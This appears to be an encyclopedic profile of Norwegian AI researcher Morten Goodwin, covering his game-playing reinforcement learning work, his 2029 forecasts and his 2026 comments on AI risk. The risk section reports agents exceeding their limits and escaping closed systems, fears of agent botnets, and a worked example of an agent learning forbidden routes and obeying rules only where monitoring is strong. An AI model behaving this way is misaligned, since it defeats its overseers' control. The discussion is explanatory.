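# Morten Goodwin on AI progress, risk and regulation

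## Who is Morten Goodwin, and what has he researched?

Morten Goodwin (born 1980) is a Norwegian computer scientist. He is professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Agder and deputy director of its Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAIR). Norwegians outside the field know him mostly for explaining AI in popular books, talks, podcasts and interviews.

According to CAIR's staff page, *Work With Us*, he gives roughly 100 popular science talks, radio interviews and television appearances a year. CAIR, which employs him, also describes him there as one of Norway's leading experts on AI. He is a working researcher with long practice in talking to people without technical training, which partly explains why Norwegian media call him. He recorded four introductory lectures for the Norwegian podcast LØRN. The first, *Rise of AI/KI, lecture 1 introduction* (2021), was meant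 for anyone willing to listen, whatever their education. In November 2023 he joined the AI researcher Inga Strümke and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström on a panel about AI's risks and opportunities, which the science podcast Vett og vitenskap published.

A few terms come up in almost everything he says. Artificial intelligence, which Norwegians shorten to KI (for *kunstig intelligens*), is the broad name for computer systems that do things people normally need intelligence for, such as recognising a face or planning a route. Much of it now rests on neural networks: programs made of many simple connected units, where training adjusts the strength of the connections until the answers come out right. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers to find patterns in data. In reinforcement learning a program learns by trial and error, with rewards for good outcomes. A language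 model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text; the models behind ChatGPT are the familiar case. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser or program code. (Researchers in reinforcement learning have an older, narrower use of "agent": the program that chooses the actions. Goodwin's game research uses the word that way.)

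The other terms come from the debate about where AI is heading. Narrow AI does one job, such as finding tumours in scans, while general AI could do almost any intellectual task a person can. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, sets duties according to how risky a use or a model is.

### From web accessibility to CAIR

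Goodwin's early research was on web accessibility, which is whether people with disabilities can use a website, such as blind people who have software read pages aloud. The international standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). In a 2012 paper listed in the *Morten Goodwin* entry of the research catalogue FIT FORTHEM, he and his co-authors analysed how to turn WCAG 2.0 into an automatic checking tool and a metric for how accessible a site is.

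A computer can easily run many of the individual tests, such as checking whether a picture has a text description, but combining the results is harder. The guidelines come with "sufficient techniques", each of which is one way to meet a requirement, and "common failures", each of which shows that a page breaks one. To give a meaningful score, the tool has to treat the two differently. A page that lacks one technique may meet the same requirement with another, so counting every missing technique as an error will mark good pages down, but a page with a common failure has failed no matter what else it gets right.

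He went on to a doctorate and then into AI. Neither CAIR's profile of him nor the university's gives a date for the doctorate. CAIR opened on 2 March 2017, according to its *Pushing the Frontier of AI Research*. Ole-Christoffer Granmo is its founding director, and Goodwin is a co-founder. The University of Agder's news article on the opening includes a group photograph of Goodwin with Granmo, Per-Arne Andersen, who later completed a doctorate, and Tor Oddbjørn Tveit, an anaesthetist from the regional hospital.

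Goodwin also heads the university's applied AI group and holds a second professorship at OsloMet. CAIR credits him with more than 200 peer-reviewed papers. In 2023 he received the NORA Award from the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Research Consortium for contributions to the AI community, education and outreach. The Norwegian government's website hosts slides by Goodwin (2019) on a national AI strategy. In January 2024 the nominating committee of the foundation Cultiva proposed him for the foundation's board. The committee's recommendation, *Valgkomiteens innstilling* (2024), is also the source for his year of birth.

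Goodwin co-founded a company called AI Experts and is its chief scientific officer, according to CAIR. His University of Agder profile, last changed in September 2023, lists him as co-founder and leading researcher there. He therefore has a commercial interest in the field he explains to the public. This does not make his advice wrong, but it is relevant when he urges Norwegian businesses to take up AI.

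### Teaching programs to play

Goodwin, Andersen and Granmo have worked together for years on reinforcement learning in real-time strategy games, the kind in which players gather resources, build a base and try to destroy each other's, all at the same time and without taking turns. Their agents build on a method called Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate, written Q(s,a), of how much reward it can expect in the long run if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and plays as well as it can from there. After each move it corrects the estimate:

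Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here *r* is the reward the program has just received, *s*′ is the situation it is now in, and max Q(s′,a′) is its estimate for the best action available there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate α sets how much one experience can change the estimate.

Suppose the old estimate of a move's value is 2, the reward is 1, the best next value is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The latest experience puts the move's value at 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is 3.5 above the old estimate. The program adds a tenth of that difference, 0.35, to get a new estimate of 2.35. Over many thousands of such corrections, a win at the end of a game raises the estimated values of the early moves that made it possible.

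For a small puzzle, the program can keep its estimates in a table. A strategy game has far too many situations for that, so a deep Q-network uses a neural network to approximate the table. In *Deep RTS*, Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo (2018) compare this approximation to JPEG compression because it saves space but loses some information, which can make training unstable.

The three built the game Deep RTS for this research. They wanted something between microRTS, a stripped-down strategy game popular with academics, and the commercial game StarCraft II, which was rich but too slow for learning on an ordinary computer. A player starts with one worker, who gathers gold, lumber and oil and puts up buildings that produce soldiers. The game ends when one side has lost everything. It has six full versions, for two to six players, and three single-player exercises, such as collecting as many resources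 as possible in a fixed time. Researchers can also make the game harder by switching on delays, which force the program to plan ahead. Without delays, an order takes effect almost at once, so the program can easily connect its action with the reward.

Deep RTS's main selling point was its speed, which matters because a program that learns by trial and error needs an enormous number of trials. The game managed 24,000 updates a second on the largest map, with 20 units per player, and 7 million in its simplest set-up. Andersen and colleagues list 11,500 for microRTS, 36,000 for the ELF platform and 60 to 144 for StarCraft II. Their headline claim, that learning is some 50,000 times faster than in existing strategy games, matches these figures only if the simplest version of Deep RTS is compared with StarCraft II. At its most demanding, Deep RTS was slower than their figure for ELF. The game's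 code page, CAIR's *Deep RTS*, later gave more than 6 million steps a second, or 2 million with graphics, on a PC with a gaming graphics card.

After 1,250 rounds of training, a deep Q-network won about 70% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. It won half of its games against an opponent that followed fixed rules, expanding towards the enemy and raising an army after about ten minutes. Andersen and colleagues rated its skill as easy to moderate, which seems fair. The aim was to check whether a program could learn in the new game at all.

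Four years later the same three addressed a more general bottleneck. Most researchers ran their experiments through OpenAI Gym, a toolkit written in Python, a convenient but slow programming language. *CaiRL* (Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo, 2022) presented a replacement written in the much faster C++, with commands so similar that Gym users could switch by changing the name of the package. The replacement also ran Java games and more than 1,300 old Flash games from the web.

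They timed both toolkits on four classic exercises, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. CaiRL ran the simulations about five times faster, and more than 80 times faster when it also had to draw the picture. Training time for a deep Q-network fell by only roughly 30%, because a faster simulator doesn't shorten the time the neural network spends learning, and the simulator had apparently taken only about a third of the total.

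The trio also wanted to cut the climate footprint of such research, but their paper misstates the savings. They report carbon emissions 20.89 times lower than Gym's without graphics and 147,578 times lower with graphics. Their own measurements show much smaller differences. Without graphics, Gym's simulations caused 0.000067 kg of CO2 and CaiRL's 0.000014 kg, a factor of about 4.8. With graphics, the figures were 0.075265 kg and 0.000051 kg, a factor of about 1,476. The published ratios look like percentages misread as multiples, with the first also inverted to give CaiRL's emissions as a share of Gym's. CaiRL still emitted far less, though these figures exclude the energy used for the learning itself.

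### What "safe" means in this work

In 2024 Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo published "Towards safe and sustainable reinforcement learning for real-time strategy games" in the journal *Information Sciences*. In this line of research, "safe" means limiting the damage a program does during training, though readers who know the word from the public debate about AI could easily misunderstand it. A reinforcement learning program learns that an action is bad by trying it. That is harmless in a game, but the three had also written in 2020 about robots in automated warehouses, where a bad experiment can wreck goods or machinery. Researchers often define the aim as getting as much reward as possible while keeping a measure of the harm done during training under a fixed limit.

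Andersen defended his doctoral thesis, on nearly the same subject, in April 2022. It presents four algorithms, two of which are designed for safety during learning in systems where failure is serious, according to University of Agder's *Advances in Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Strategy Games* (2022). All four are "model-based", which means that the program builds a model of how its surroundings respond and can use it to predict the results of an action. "Sustainable" refers to using less computation and so less energy, which was also a concern with CaiRL.

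This work is now dated as game research. By the time of the CaiRL paper, other researchers had trained a program to grandmaster level in StarCraft II, the game that Andersen and colleagues had called the ultimate goal in 2018. Deep reinforcement learning took longer to succeed in microRTS, a simpler game. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes the first such agent to win that game's annual competition. Hand-written programs had won most of the five earlier rounds, partly because training an agent took so much computing power. Today developers use reinforcement learning mainly to train language models and the AI agents they build on them.

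### Readable rules, fish and grain

Many of Goodwin's publications concern the Tsetlin machine, a method that CAIR promotes as a greener and more transparent alternative to neural networks. Granmo invented it in 2018, and the University of Agder's *Ole-Christoffer Granmo is AI researcher of the decade* reports that NORA gave him that title for the invention. Goodwin has often co-authored papers that extend and apply the method.

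A Tsetlin machine learns rules that a person can read. It consists of many small units, each of which learns through rewards and penalties whether to include one condition in a rule. A rule for sorting film reviews might be "contains *dull* and does not contain *never*". The rules then vote on the answer. Anyone can check which rules applied, whereas the basis for a neural network's answer is spread over thousands or millions of numbers. Goodwin and his colleagues have tried the method on dengue forecasts for the Philippines, on the meaning of ambiguous words and, in a 2023 comparison with deep neural networks, on recommendation systems.

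Much of the rest is applied work, often with deep learning. He has helped to develop image recognition that finds wounds and lice on farmed salmon, and a way for marine biologists to recognise individual fish in a wild population. The 7.4-million-kroner KORNMO project uses satellite and agricultural data to improve grain production. His health papers cover brain tumours and prostate cancer in MRI scans, sleep stages, and fall detection on video. CAIR also lists him as a leader or major participant in an 80-million-kroner national computing facility for AI and in a project to automate building permits.

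### Where his expertise lies

Goodwin has built simulators, trained agents in them and applied neural networks to practical problems. He has also done safety research, in his papers on safe reinforcement learning. His Tsetlin work serves a related purpose by making decisions open to inspection, and he has co-written several papers on how to limit misinformation on social media.

Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, is a different speciality. Much of it now concerns frontier models, the most capable general systems of the day. The papers that the University of Agder lists for Goodwin between 2018 and 2024 do not address that question for large language models. The two fields do share a difficulty. As Andersen and colleagues write in the CaiRL paper, it is hard to define a reward for complex environments that leads to training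 that is both efficient and safe. Goodwin has faced this problem in practice, but an agent in Deep RTS plays only one game, and researchers can learn most of what they want to know about it from its win rate. No comparable score exists for whether a general system, used by millions of people for purposes nobody listed beforehand, is doing what its makers meant. Goodwin can speak from his own research about how learning systems work and where they fail in ordinary use, but when he discusses what far more capable systems might do, he speaks as a well-informed researcher from a related field.

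## What does he say AI is, and how far does he expect it to go?

Goodwin set out his view of AI for general readers in *AI. Myten om maskinene* ("AI: The Myth of the Machines"), published by Norway's Humanist forlag. The book dates from about 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in the autumn of 2022, since the notes to LØRN's *Rise of AI/KI, lecture 2 examples* mention a 2021 episode in which he talked about his new book.

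### The myth of the machines

The publisher, Humanist forlag, opens its presentation of *Myten om maskinene* with two popular predictions, that robots will soon take everybody's job and that autonomous weapons we have lost control of will wipe us out. It writes that most of this is fortunately made up. According to the publisher, AI could already work out what you will buy before you have decided, discover new antibiotics and work as a psychologist. It could also go badly wrong, as with courtroom algorithms that treat African Americans more harshly than others, chatbots that praise Nazism, and self-driving cars that mistake people for plastic bags. The publisher regards conscious AI as fantasy, along with AI that shows signs of life or has even a simple moral compass, and says nobody has any idea how these could come about.

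These are the publisher's words, written to sell a book, and Goodwin's own may well be more careful. Still, the outline of his view is clear enough. He thinks AI is already useful and already does harm through ordinary errors and bias, and that stories about machines waking up or taking over are a distraction.

The remark about consciousness is no comfort about jobs or weapons, because a program can take over a bookkeeper's job or steer a drone into a target without being conscious. Not knowing how to make a machine conscious doesn't mean it can't happen, particularly in a field where engineers train systems to do things that nobody knows how to program by hand. It was also easier for a publisher to be lighthearted about killer machines in 2021 than in September 2026, when Anthropic's own chief executive called for a slower pace, as forskning.no reported in *KI-apokalypse nå?* (2026).

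Before Goodwin, another Norwegian author, the Aftenposten technology journalist Per Kristian Bjørkeng, had also started from the myths about AI in a book subtitled *The invisible revolution*. According to Books from Norway's *Artificial intelligence*, Bjørkeng traces a breakthrough by a small research group in 2012 that will bring the future much earlier than experts had expected. Goodwin's publisher instead emphasizes how much of the talk about the future is made up.

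### Narrow AI, general AI and ChatGPT

Goodwin's first LØRN lecture, from August 2021, covered the history of AI in five minutes, then explained the difference between narrow and general AI and gave examples of AI already used in everyday life. LØRN chose a line of his as a motto: "You have to understand the data concerning your problem." The second lecture covered his favourite examples, including games and the use of AI in the pandemic, and people's responsibility for asking the right questions. In the third, *Rise of AI/KI, lecture 3 tools*, he advised start-ups on how to begin and discussed how rapidly AI had grown.

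The motto is good advice for narrow AI. In 2021, a company that wanted to predict which customers would leave had to define the problem, gather examples and train a model on them. Training on the wrong examples produced the wrong model. ChatGPT let people skip most of these steps. Someone who wants a summary or a translation can just ask for it, and the same model does both.

Goodwin took up the new systems quickly. The University of Agder lists talks he gave in 2023 and 2024 called "The truth about artificial intelligence", including versions for schools and for government, and others about a new era for the police and for tourism. The titles fit the university's description of his main focus, which is AI's potential and demystifying his field. The university also lists a 2024 item by Goodwin, Ole Kristian Berg and Nils Kristian Reppen titled "ChatGPT got an A in the anatomy exam".

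His clearest statement on general AI comes from an episode of the Norwegian podcast *Game Over?*, in which he and his colleague Per-Arne Andersen made ten predictions for 2029. Communications staff at the University of Agder wrote an English account of the episode, *Researchers predict 10 ways artificial intelligence will shape the coming years*, which the university paid for and Science Norway published. The staff define general AI as a system that can master multiple tasks as well as humans do, unlike ChatGPT, which is good at text, and Midjourney, which is good at images.

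That is an awkward place to draw the line. People do many different jobs in text, such as writing contracts, programs, diagnoses and proofs, so a system that is good at text in general is already a long way from narrow AI. "Multiple tasks" is also a much lower standard than "almost any intellectual task", and the leading language models of 2026 meet it easily.

Andersen did not expect general AI by 2029, but he thought there might be "some kind of Frankenstein AI" that combined many forms of AI. Goodwin agreed that true general AI would not arrive within five years, but he expected a surprise breakthrough to bring it closer. He has given no year or probability for its arrival, so it is hard to tell whether he had 2032 or 2080 in mind.

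Other forecasters have since moved their dates much closer. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts may also turn out wrong. But "not by 2029" was a fairly ordinary view in 2024, while at the end of 2026 it needs an argument, and Science Norway's account includes none from Goodwin and Andersen.

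### Ten predictions for 2029

The University of Agder lists the Norwegian version of the article under 2024, so about half of the five years have passed. Goodwin made most of the predictions, though he and Andersen share several and one is Andersen's alone.

| Prediction | Who made it | Can it be checked? |
|---|---|---|
| An arms race in AI weapons, with China ahead | Goodwin on drone swarms; Andersen on AI as a better strategist than generals; both on China | The race, yes; the leader, hardly |
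| AI-made films, music, books and games become the standard | Goodwin | Only with a threshold for "standard" |
| Exams disappear and universities change | Goodwin | Yes |
| AI helps politicians decide on anything from bike paths to hospitals | Goodwin | Partly |
| Fewer tasks need people, and the remaining jobs mean more | Both; Andersen adds protests | The first half |
| Coding becomes a thing of the past | Goodwin | Yes |
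| Tiny robots with AI repair the body, and anti-ageing research gains ground | Both; Goodwin on ageing | The repairs |
| AI robots explore space, with Elon Musk in the lead | Goodwin | Partly |
| No general AI yet, but a step towards it | Both; Goodwin on the breakthrough | Yes, once the term has a definition |
| Assistants know what users want before they do | Andersen | Yes |

"I don't think exams will exist in five years," Goodwin said, and he asked why we should test something that AI does better than us. He expects colleges and universities to survive in a different form. He also expects primary and secondary schools to last, because children learn there to be human, get along with others and master the basics.

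Forskerforum's *Vil forby KI-sensur* describes an argument in Norway in November 2026 over who should grade university exams. A government committee led by the physicist Anders Malthe-Sørenssen had just concluded that universities should not use AI to grade exams, even to help a human examiner. The committee accepted that developers could already build systems that often grade as well as academics, but it objected that nobody can easily check how such a system reached a grade, that it may carry over bias from its training data, and that the law forbids its use. Two researchers at the University of Oslo, Stefan Schauber and Gunnar Rye Bergersen, laughed at the proposed ban. Schauber said it came five years too late, since so many teachers already check answers with AI.

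Universities are under pressure to change their exams. Amundsen reported in *Rektor* (2026) that the rector of the University of Stavanger wants universities to rethink teaching, exams and grading, and Lindahl asked in *KI i høyere utdanning* (2026) whether it was time to ban the home exam. But a ban would most likely mean more supervised exams. Goodwin's prediction has until 2029 to come true, and at present it looks likely to fail.

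The problem is his reason for it. An exam shows what a student has learned, whether or not a machine would have scored higher. Schools kept testing arithmetic after calculators became cheap. ChatGPT's A in anatomy is a good reason to stop trusting answers that students write at home, but patients will still want to know that their surgeon passed. Goodwin himself expects schools to keep teaching foundational knowledge, and teachers will need some way to check who has learned it.

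Goodwin's prediction about coding has held up much better. He said that people would instruct programs to write code for them, and that the important skill would be knowing what to ask for, which he called purchasing competence. This is close to his 2021 motto about understanding your problem, though it leaves out the data. Both parts of the prediction fit what Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports: by October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, while about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Science Norway also reports that the two researchers expect software development to disappear as a job within a few years. That is a different claim, because someone who no longer types code but spends the day specifying, checking and correcting it is still a software developer.

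Andersen's prediction about assistants has half come true. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. The agents can browse, send email and make purchases without waiting for an instruction each time, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Andersen's other example, a household robot that has dinner ready the moment its owner feels hungry, is not for sale.

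**Work.** Goodwin's main point about jobs was that people tie earning money to finding meaning, though the two need not go together. Andersen expected people who lost their jobs to feel that they had lost their identity, and to protest. The researchers left open whether workers or owners of capital would gain. So far the losses are modest, at least in the United States. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies there blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and it estimates that data centres have meanwhile added 319,000 construction jobs above the trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The layoff figure is rough, because companies have their own reasons for blaming AI or not mentioning it, but it is far from the mass replacement that Goodwin's publisher had called made up.

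**Films and unions.** Goodwin thought Hollywood's unions would be as powerless against AI as the typographers' unions were when computers and printers arrived in the 1980s. Yet the writers' and actors' unions had already won contract limits on the use of AI in 2023, after long strikes. A newspaper owner could replace the typographers' whole craft with a machine, but a studio still needs a famous actor's consent to use their face. The comparison may hold better for illustrators or composers of background music, who have less to bargain with.

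**Politics.** Goodwin hoped that AI would spare politicians from convening committees and weighing conflicting expert opinions. Norway did convene a committee when it had to decide what to do about AI in higher education. AI can help with the groundwork, and in 2023 he, Andersen and Gjermund Lanestedt wrote about a more intelligent state administration in the journal *Stat og styring*. But experts who disagree about a bike path often agree on the traffic figures and differ on how much parking is worth, which more computation does not settle.

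The remaining three predictions are hard to score. Andersen said the military race had already begun, and no public ranking exists that could show China leads it. Robots that heal tissue inside patients by 2029 would need to get through clinical trials very fast. On the space prediction, Science Norway says travel between planets takes thousands of years. That is true of travel between stars, but a probe reaches Mars in months. Rovers on Mars were already steering themselves around rocks before 2024, so a modest version of the prediction had come true before Goodwin made it.

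In both his correct and his mistaken forecasts, he predicts what people will do with the technology from what it can do. This works where a company can simply adopt a better tool, as with code, but works badly where an institution exists for some further purpose, such as certifying doctors or settling whose interests count. He was more cautious about general AI, and that may be the forecast where he expected too little.

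### Is ChatGPT's intelligence "just as real" as ours?

Goodwin goes further than in any of the predictions in *Håndbok i kunstig intelligens* ("Handbook of Artificial Intelligence"), his recent guide for students and staff in higher education. He writes on page 19 that AI is not the opposite of human intelligence, and that the intelligence that arises in ChatGPT is just as real as the intelligence that arises in humans.

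Geir Holme, a librarian, and Ellen Sofia Nilsson Espeland, a lecturer, both at Kristiania University College in Norway, objected. Holme and Espeland (2026), in *Problematisk håndbok i kunstig intelligens*, call the claim so oversimplified that it borders on being wrong. ChatGPT, they write, has no inner life, no feelings and no consciousness, and no established relation to truth. They add that students already trust its answers too much, and that Goodwin states the claim as a fact without arguing for it. (Most of their article concerns his advice to students, which is a separate dispute.)

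Feelings are the easiest of these to set aside. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems, learn and reason, a system can have it without being sad or pleased about anything. Emotions help people decide what matters, so a machine without them may reason differently, but any difference should show in its answers.

Consciousness is a harder question because of the word "real". People solve many problems without being aware of it, as when a name comes back to someone an hour after they stopped trying to remember it. That suggests intelligence can exist without consciousness. But the philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program which manipulates symbols by rules understands nothing, however good its replies are. Anyone who agrees with him, and who thinks real intelligence requires understanding, will say that ChatGPT only imitates intelligence. Goodwin's sentence takes a side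 in that argument, and Holme and Espeland are right that he should give his readers a reason.

The objection about truth does concern intelligence. A language model first learns to predict text, and a false sentence can be as predictable as a true one. Later training can reward correct answers, but models still produce made-up claims in confident language. Often failing to distinguish what one knows from what merely sounds right is a defect of intelligence. But people have this defect too, and it varies in degree, which researchers can measure by counting errors. The defect is a reason not to rely on ChatGPT, as Holme and Espeland want students to remember, but a much weaker reason to deny that the model is intelligent.

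Holme and Espeland's worry about trust concerns how the sentence affects students who read it. The sentence could be true and still be unwise to tell a first-year student on page 19. They also treat Goodwin as saying that artificial and human intelligence are the same, which he did not say. Two things can be equally real without being the same. An octopus's eye is as real as a human eye, though it evolved separately and has a different structure.

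Elsewhere in the article they do address ability, claiming that a language model is never better than the material it was trained on. This is mistaken, because reinforcement learning, Goodwin's own field, lets a program discover moves that no human has shown it, and language models have proved theorems that were in nobody's training data. They use the claim to argue that telling ChatGPT it is the world's best teacher does not make it one, and that point is sound.

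The claim can fit the earlier book, as long as intelligence and consciousness are separate things. In the same presentation, Humanist forlag wrote of "intelligent robots" and denied that anyone knew how to make AI conscious. The emphasis has shifted from what the machines lack to what they have in common with us, and five years of language models would be enough to explain that.

It fits less well with a comparison Goodwin made in August 2026, when he told a writer from his own university that we do not blame the hammer if a house ends up crooked because the carpenter used his tools badly (*Det er greit å bruke KI*, Digi.no, 2026). He was talking about responsibility for texts that people write with AI, and there he has a point, because whoever signs a text answers for it. But a hammer makes no choices, while ChatGPT picks the words and an AI agent also picks the next step, sometimes a bad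 one that its user never asked for. If real intelligence goes into those choices, a carpenter's apprentice would be a closer comparison, because an apprentice needs supervision.

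## Does he think AI could cause a catastrophe?

Goodwin commented on the latest warnings about AI on 13 September 2026, in an interview with NRK, Norway's public broadcaster. That week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, backed him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed.

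Amodei wanted companies to spend enough time securing their models, and outsiders to confirm that they had, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI-topp dypt bekymret* reports. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He worried that AI models had begun to help build their own successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Such an attack would be a catastrophe by most standards, but far less severe than the end of humanity, and the two predictions require different evidence. Goodwin's reply in the NRK interview is about agents that hack, so it addresses Amodei's fear more directly than Hubinger's.

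### A hostile civilisation

*KI-toppsjefar fryktar utviklinga* (Kræmer and Rønning, 2026) sets Goodwin's comments beside those of Tore Wig, a professor of political science at the University of Oslo. Wig had recently written in the newspaper Morgenbladet that the runaway development of AI was like meeting a hostile civilisation. Wig accepts that the agents are only code, but he thinks they show signs of agency and organisation and behave like systems that could threaten people as an opponent does. He cites agents that got out of closed systems during training and how fast the models are improving. He does not expect companies to regulate themselves in such an intense race, so he wants the state to do it.

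The comparison rests on the difference between an opponent and a hazard. A flood doesn't adapt to the wall engineers build against it, but a burglar who finds the door locked will try the window. An agent that tries one route after another until something works is more like the burglar, whatever is or isn't going on inside it, so preparing only for accidents will leave some routes unguarded.

Wig thinks it unlikely that human civilisation is about to end. But he says that a person who learns they have a 10% chance of getting cancer in the next year should take it seriously, and that the same goes for AI. The analogy makes the danger sound more immediate than Hubinger's figure, which covered a decade. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. Doctors can also base their estimate on the records of thousands of earlier patients, but nobody has such records for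 civilisations that built such machines.

Still, Wig's conclusion doesn't depend on the 10% figure. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. The roughness of the estimate isn't a good enough reason for a government to ignore a danger of that size.

### "Built to hack"

Goodwin backs much of what Wig says, but thinks it gets a little exaggerated when people come close to giving the agents human qualities. He told NRK that developers built the agents to cooperate with other agents and to try to hack, and that they manage to hack when somebody sets them to it. He added that they can do quite a lot more now than before. According to the subheading above his comments, he thinks "it" is exaggerated, which is broader than his objection in this reply to how people describe the agents.

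The reply explains why the agents are good at hacking, but it gives no reason to think that they will stay within the limits their developers set, and control depends on their doing so. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI has published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, including some in which they acted outside their limits.

Reinforcement learning, Goodwin's own field, offers a fuller explanation than the one he gave NRK, and like his, it doesn't assume that AI has human qualities. Developers might train an agent to break into a test computer and give it 10 points for each success. If a permitted route works in 20% of attempts and a forbidden one in 60%, the permitted route earns 2 points on average and the forbidden one 6, so training makes the agent more likely to take the forbidden one. To reverse this, the developers have to deduct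 more than 4 points for every attempt by the forbidden route, or more than 8 for each attempt they catch if their monitoring catches only half. Even then, an agent that can tell where the monitoring is weak may learn to keep the rules only where it is strong.

The agent in this example breaks the rules because its developers rewarded success and enforced the limits poorly, not because it hates anyone or wants to be free. It is therefore not very reassuring that someone built the agent to hack, since the training that made it good at breaking into systems can also make it bad at staying out of those that are off limits.

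But Goodwin is right that describing AI in human terms can mislead. Amodei described a swarm of agents that behaved like a fanatical, devoted collective. Coxon told CBS News, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), that the development of AI doesn't look so different from "Terminator". An agent that keeps at a task for hours may have neither a fanatic's convictions nor a hostile civilisation's interests, which its neighbours can bargain over. Its developers will probably get further by changing its training or cutting off its access to other computers than by treating it as an enemy. Readers who find it absurd to call software fanatical may also stop reading before they learn what the software did.

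The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that treating a system *as if* it had beliefs and goals is often the best way to predict it. Someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves better by assuming that it wants to win, without supposing that it will enjoy winning. Wig's comparison is useful in this sense, as long as nobody infers things that the behaviour doesn't show, such as resentment of humans or loyalty among agents.

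Goodwin's objection is consistent with the claim in his handbook that ChatGPT's intelligence is as real as ours. But although a system without a person's fears or ambitions avoids some dangers, it may also lack the motives that hold people back, such as sympathy and shame, which would create other dangers.

Anyone who backs much of Wig's argument must take the loss of control over AI seriously. That concern contrasts with the tone of the publisher's presentation of Goodwin's earlier book, which called most talk of killer machines made up. But Wig makes claims about escaped agents, rapid progress, the companies and the state, and in the exchange Goodwin confirms in his own words only that the agents have become more capable. He could hold that view and still think extinction very unlikely.

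Goodwin's reply to Wig does not show whether he thinks the companies should slow down. It would fit with support for Amodei, who wants more time partly because the agents are becoming more capable. It would fit equally well with letting development continue at full speed and putting stricter limits on what the agents can access. NRK writes in its introduction to the article that "Norwegian experts" support the executives, but does not name any there.

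### Other Norwegian experts

Four days after the NRK interview, the technology news site Digi.no asked several Norwegian experts whether AI could wipe us out. Kristian Wold of the non-profit organisation Tryggere KI ("Safer AI") told Resvoll (2026), in *Kan KI utslette oss?*, that nobody can dismiss the possibility. He said that agents had acted outside their limits that summer, and that the potential for harm would be enormous if such systems became much smarter and stayed as hard to control. He declined to predict how it would happen, comparing this to guessing how Magnus Carlsen would beat him at chess, since he would have to be as good as Carlsen to foresee all of Carlsen's moves.

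Wold's analogy shows why the lack of a detailed scenario is not reassuring. But we know from his thousands of past games that Carlsen would win, and there is no such record for a contest between humanity and a superintelligent machine. The belief that the machine would win therefore has to rest on argument.

Michael Riegler, a professor at OsloMet, where Goodwin has his second post, does not believe, from what we have seen so far, that AI will lead to extinction. He says that Coxon's and Hubinger's predictions rest on weak data and that estimates vary widely. Even Coxon's deadline is reported differently, as Kræmer and Rønning give 2030 while Teknisk Ukeblad reports "within ten years". Riegler adds that experts in the fields AI might threaten do not necessarily share the industry's scenarios. This is a good objection, since whether an engineered virus could kill everyone is a question for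 virologists and epidemiologists at least as much as for programmers.

His doubts about the two men's knowledge and access are less convincing in Hubinger's case, because Hubinger's job is to keep models under control. Weak data also don't justify a low estimate any more than a high one. Riegler does want people to take the risk seriously, but calmly.

Ole-Christoffer Granmo, Goodwin's superior at CAIR and long-standing co-author, is probably the closest to him. Granmo told Resvoll that the technology has become much more powerful in a short time and is still unreliable, so the number of tasks we hand over to it matters most. The risk arises both when systems act on their own and when people trust them too much. He also said that the systems will always be able to do things in unexpected ways. Goodwin's reply to Wig leaves out this possibility, that an agent may do the job it was built for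 by a method nobody foresaw.

Two others were sceptical of the warnings for different reasons. Mehammer (2026) reports in *KI-bransjens mektigste vil bremse utviklingen* that the AI researcher Ishita Barua called the appeals for a slowdown fear rhetoric and saw reason to question the motives behind them. A large AI company may gain from talk of how powerful its products are, or from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Such a motive is harder to find for Coxon, who gave up his job, or for the more than 1,000 AI employees who had signed a similar appeal to the US government in July. Distrust of the companies is in any case a reason to want independent checks, which Amodei had also asked for.

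Elisabeth Austad Asser, who has a doctorate in AI and ethics, made a point closer to Goodwin's objection in the University of Agder's article for forskning.no. She said we should listen to the technology giants because what they are developing is powerful, but remember that AI does not act of its own free will. Few people who fear AI agents think it does, and the agent in the training example above takes the forbidden route without having free will.

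### Open data in the wrong hands

In Goodwin's earlier warnings, people cause the harm. For example, his predictions for 2029, published by Science Norway, include an arms race in drone swarms. He went into more detail about open public data, warning in an episode of his podcast on AI that its combination with AI poses a major risk to Norwegian society, according to the University of Agder's press release *Open data threatens Norway's security* (8 August 2024). Goodwin called this a paradox because he needs as much public data as he can get for his research, and so do people who want to harm Norway.

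Norwegian authorities publish maps of bridges, tunnels and power grids, figures on traffic and public transport, staff directories, and much of the correspondence between civil servants. A national database called Doffin shows which companies have won public contracts and what the authorities have bought. All of this information has good uses, and most of the individual pieces look harmless.

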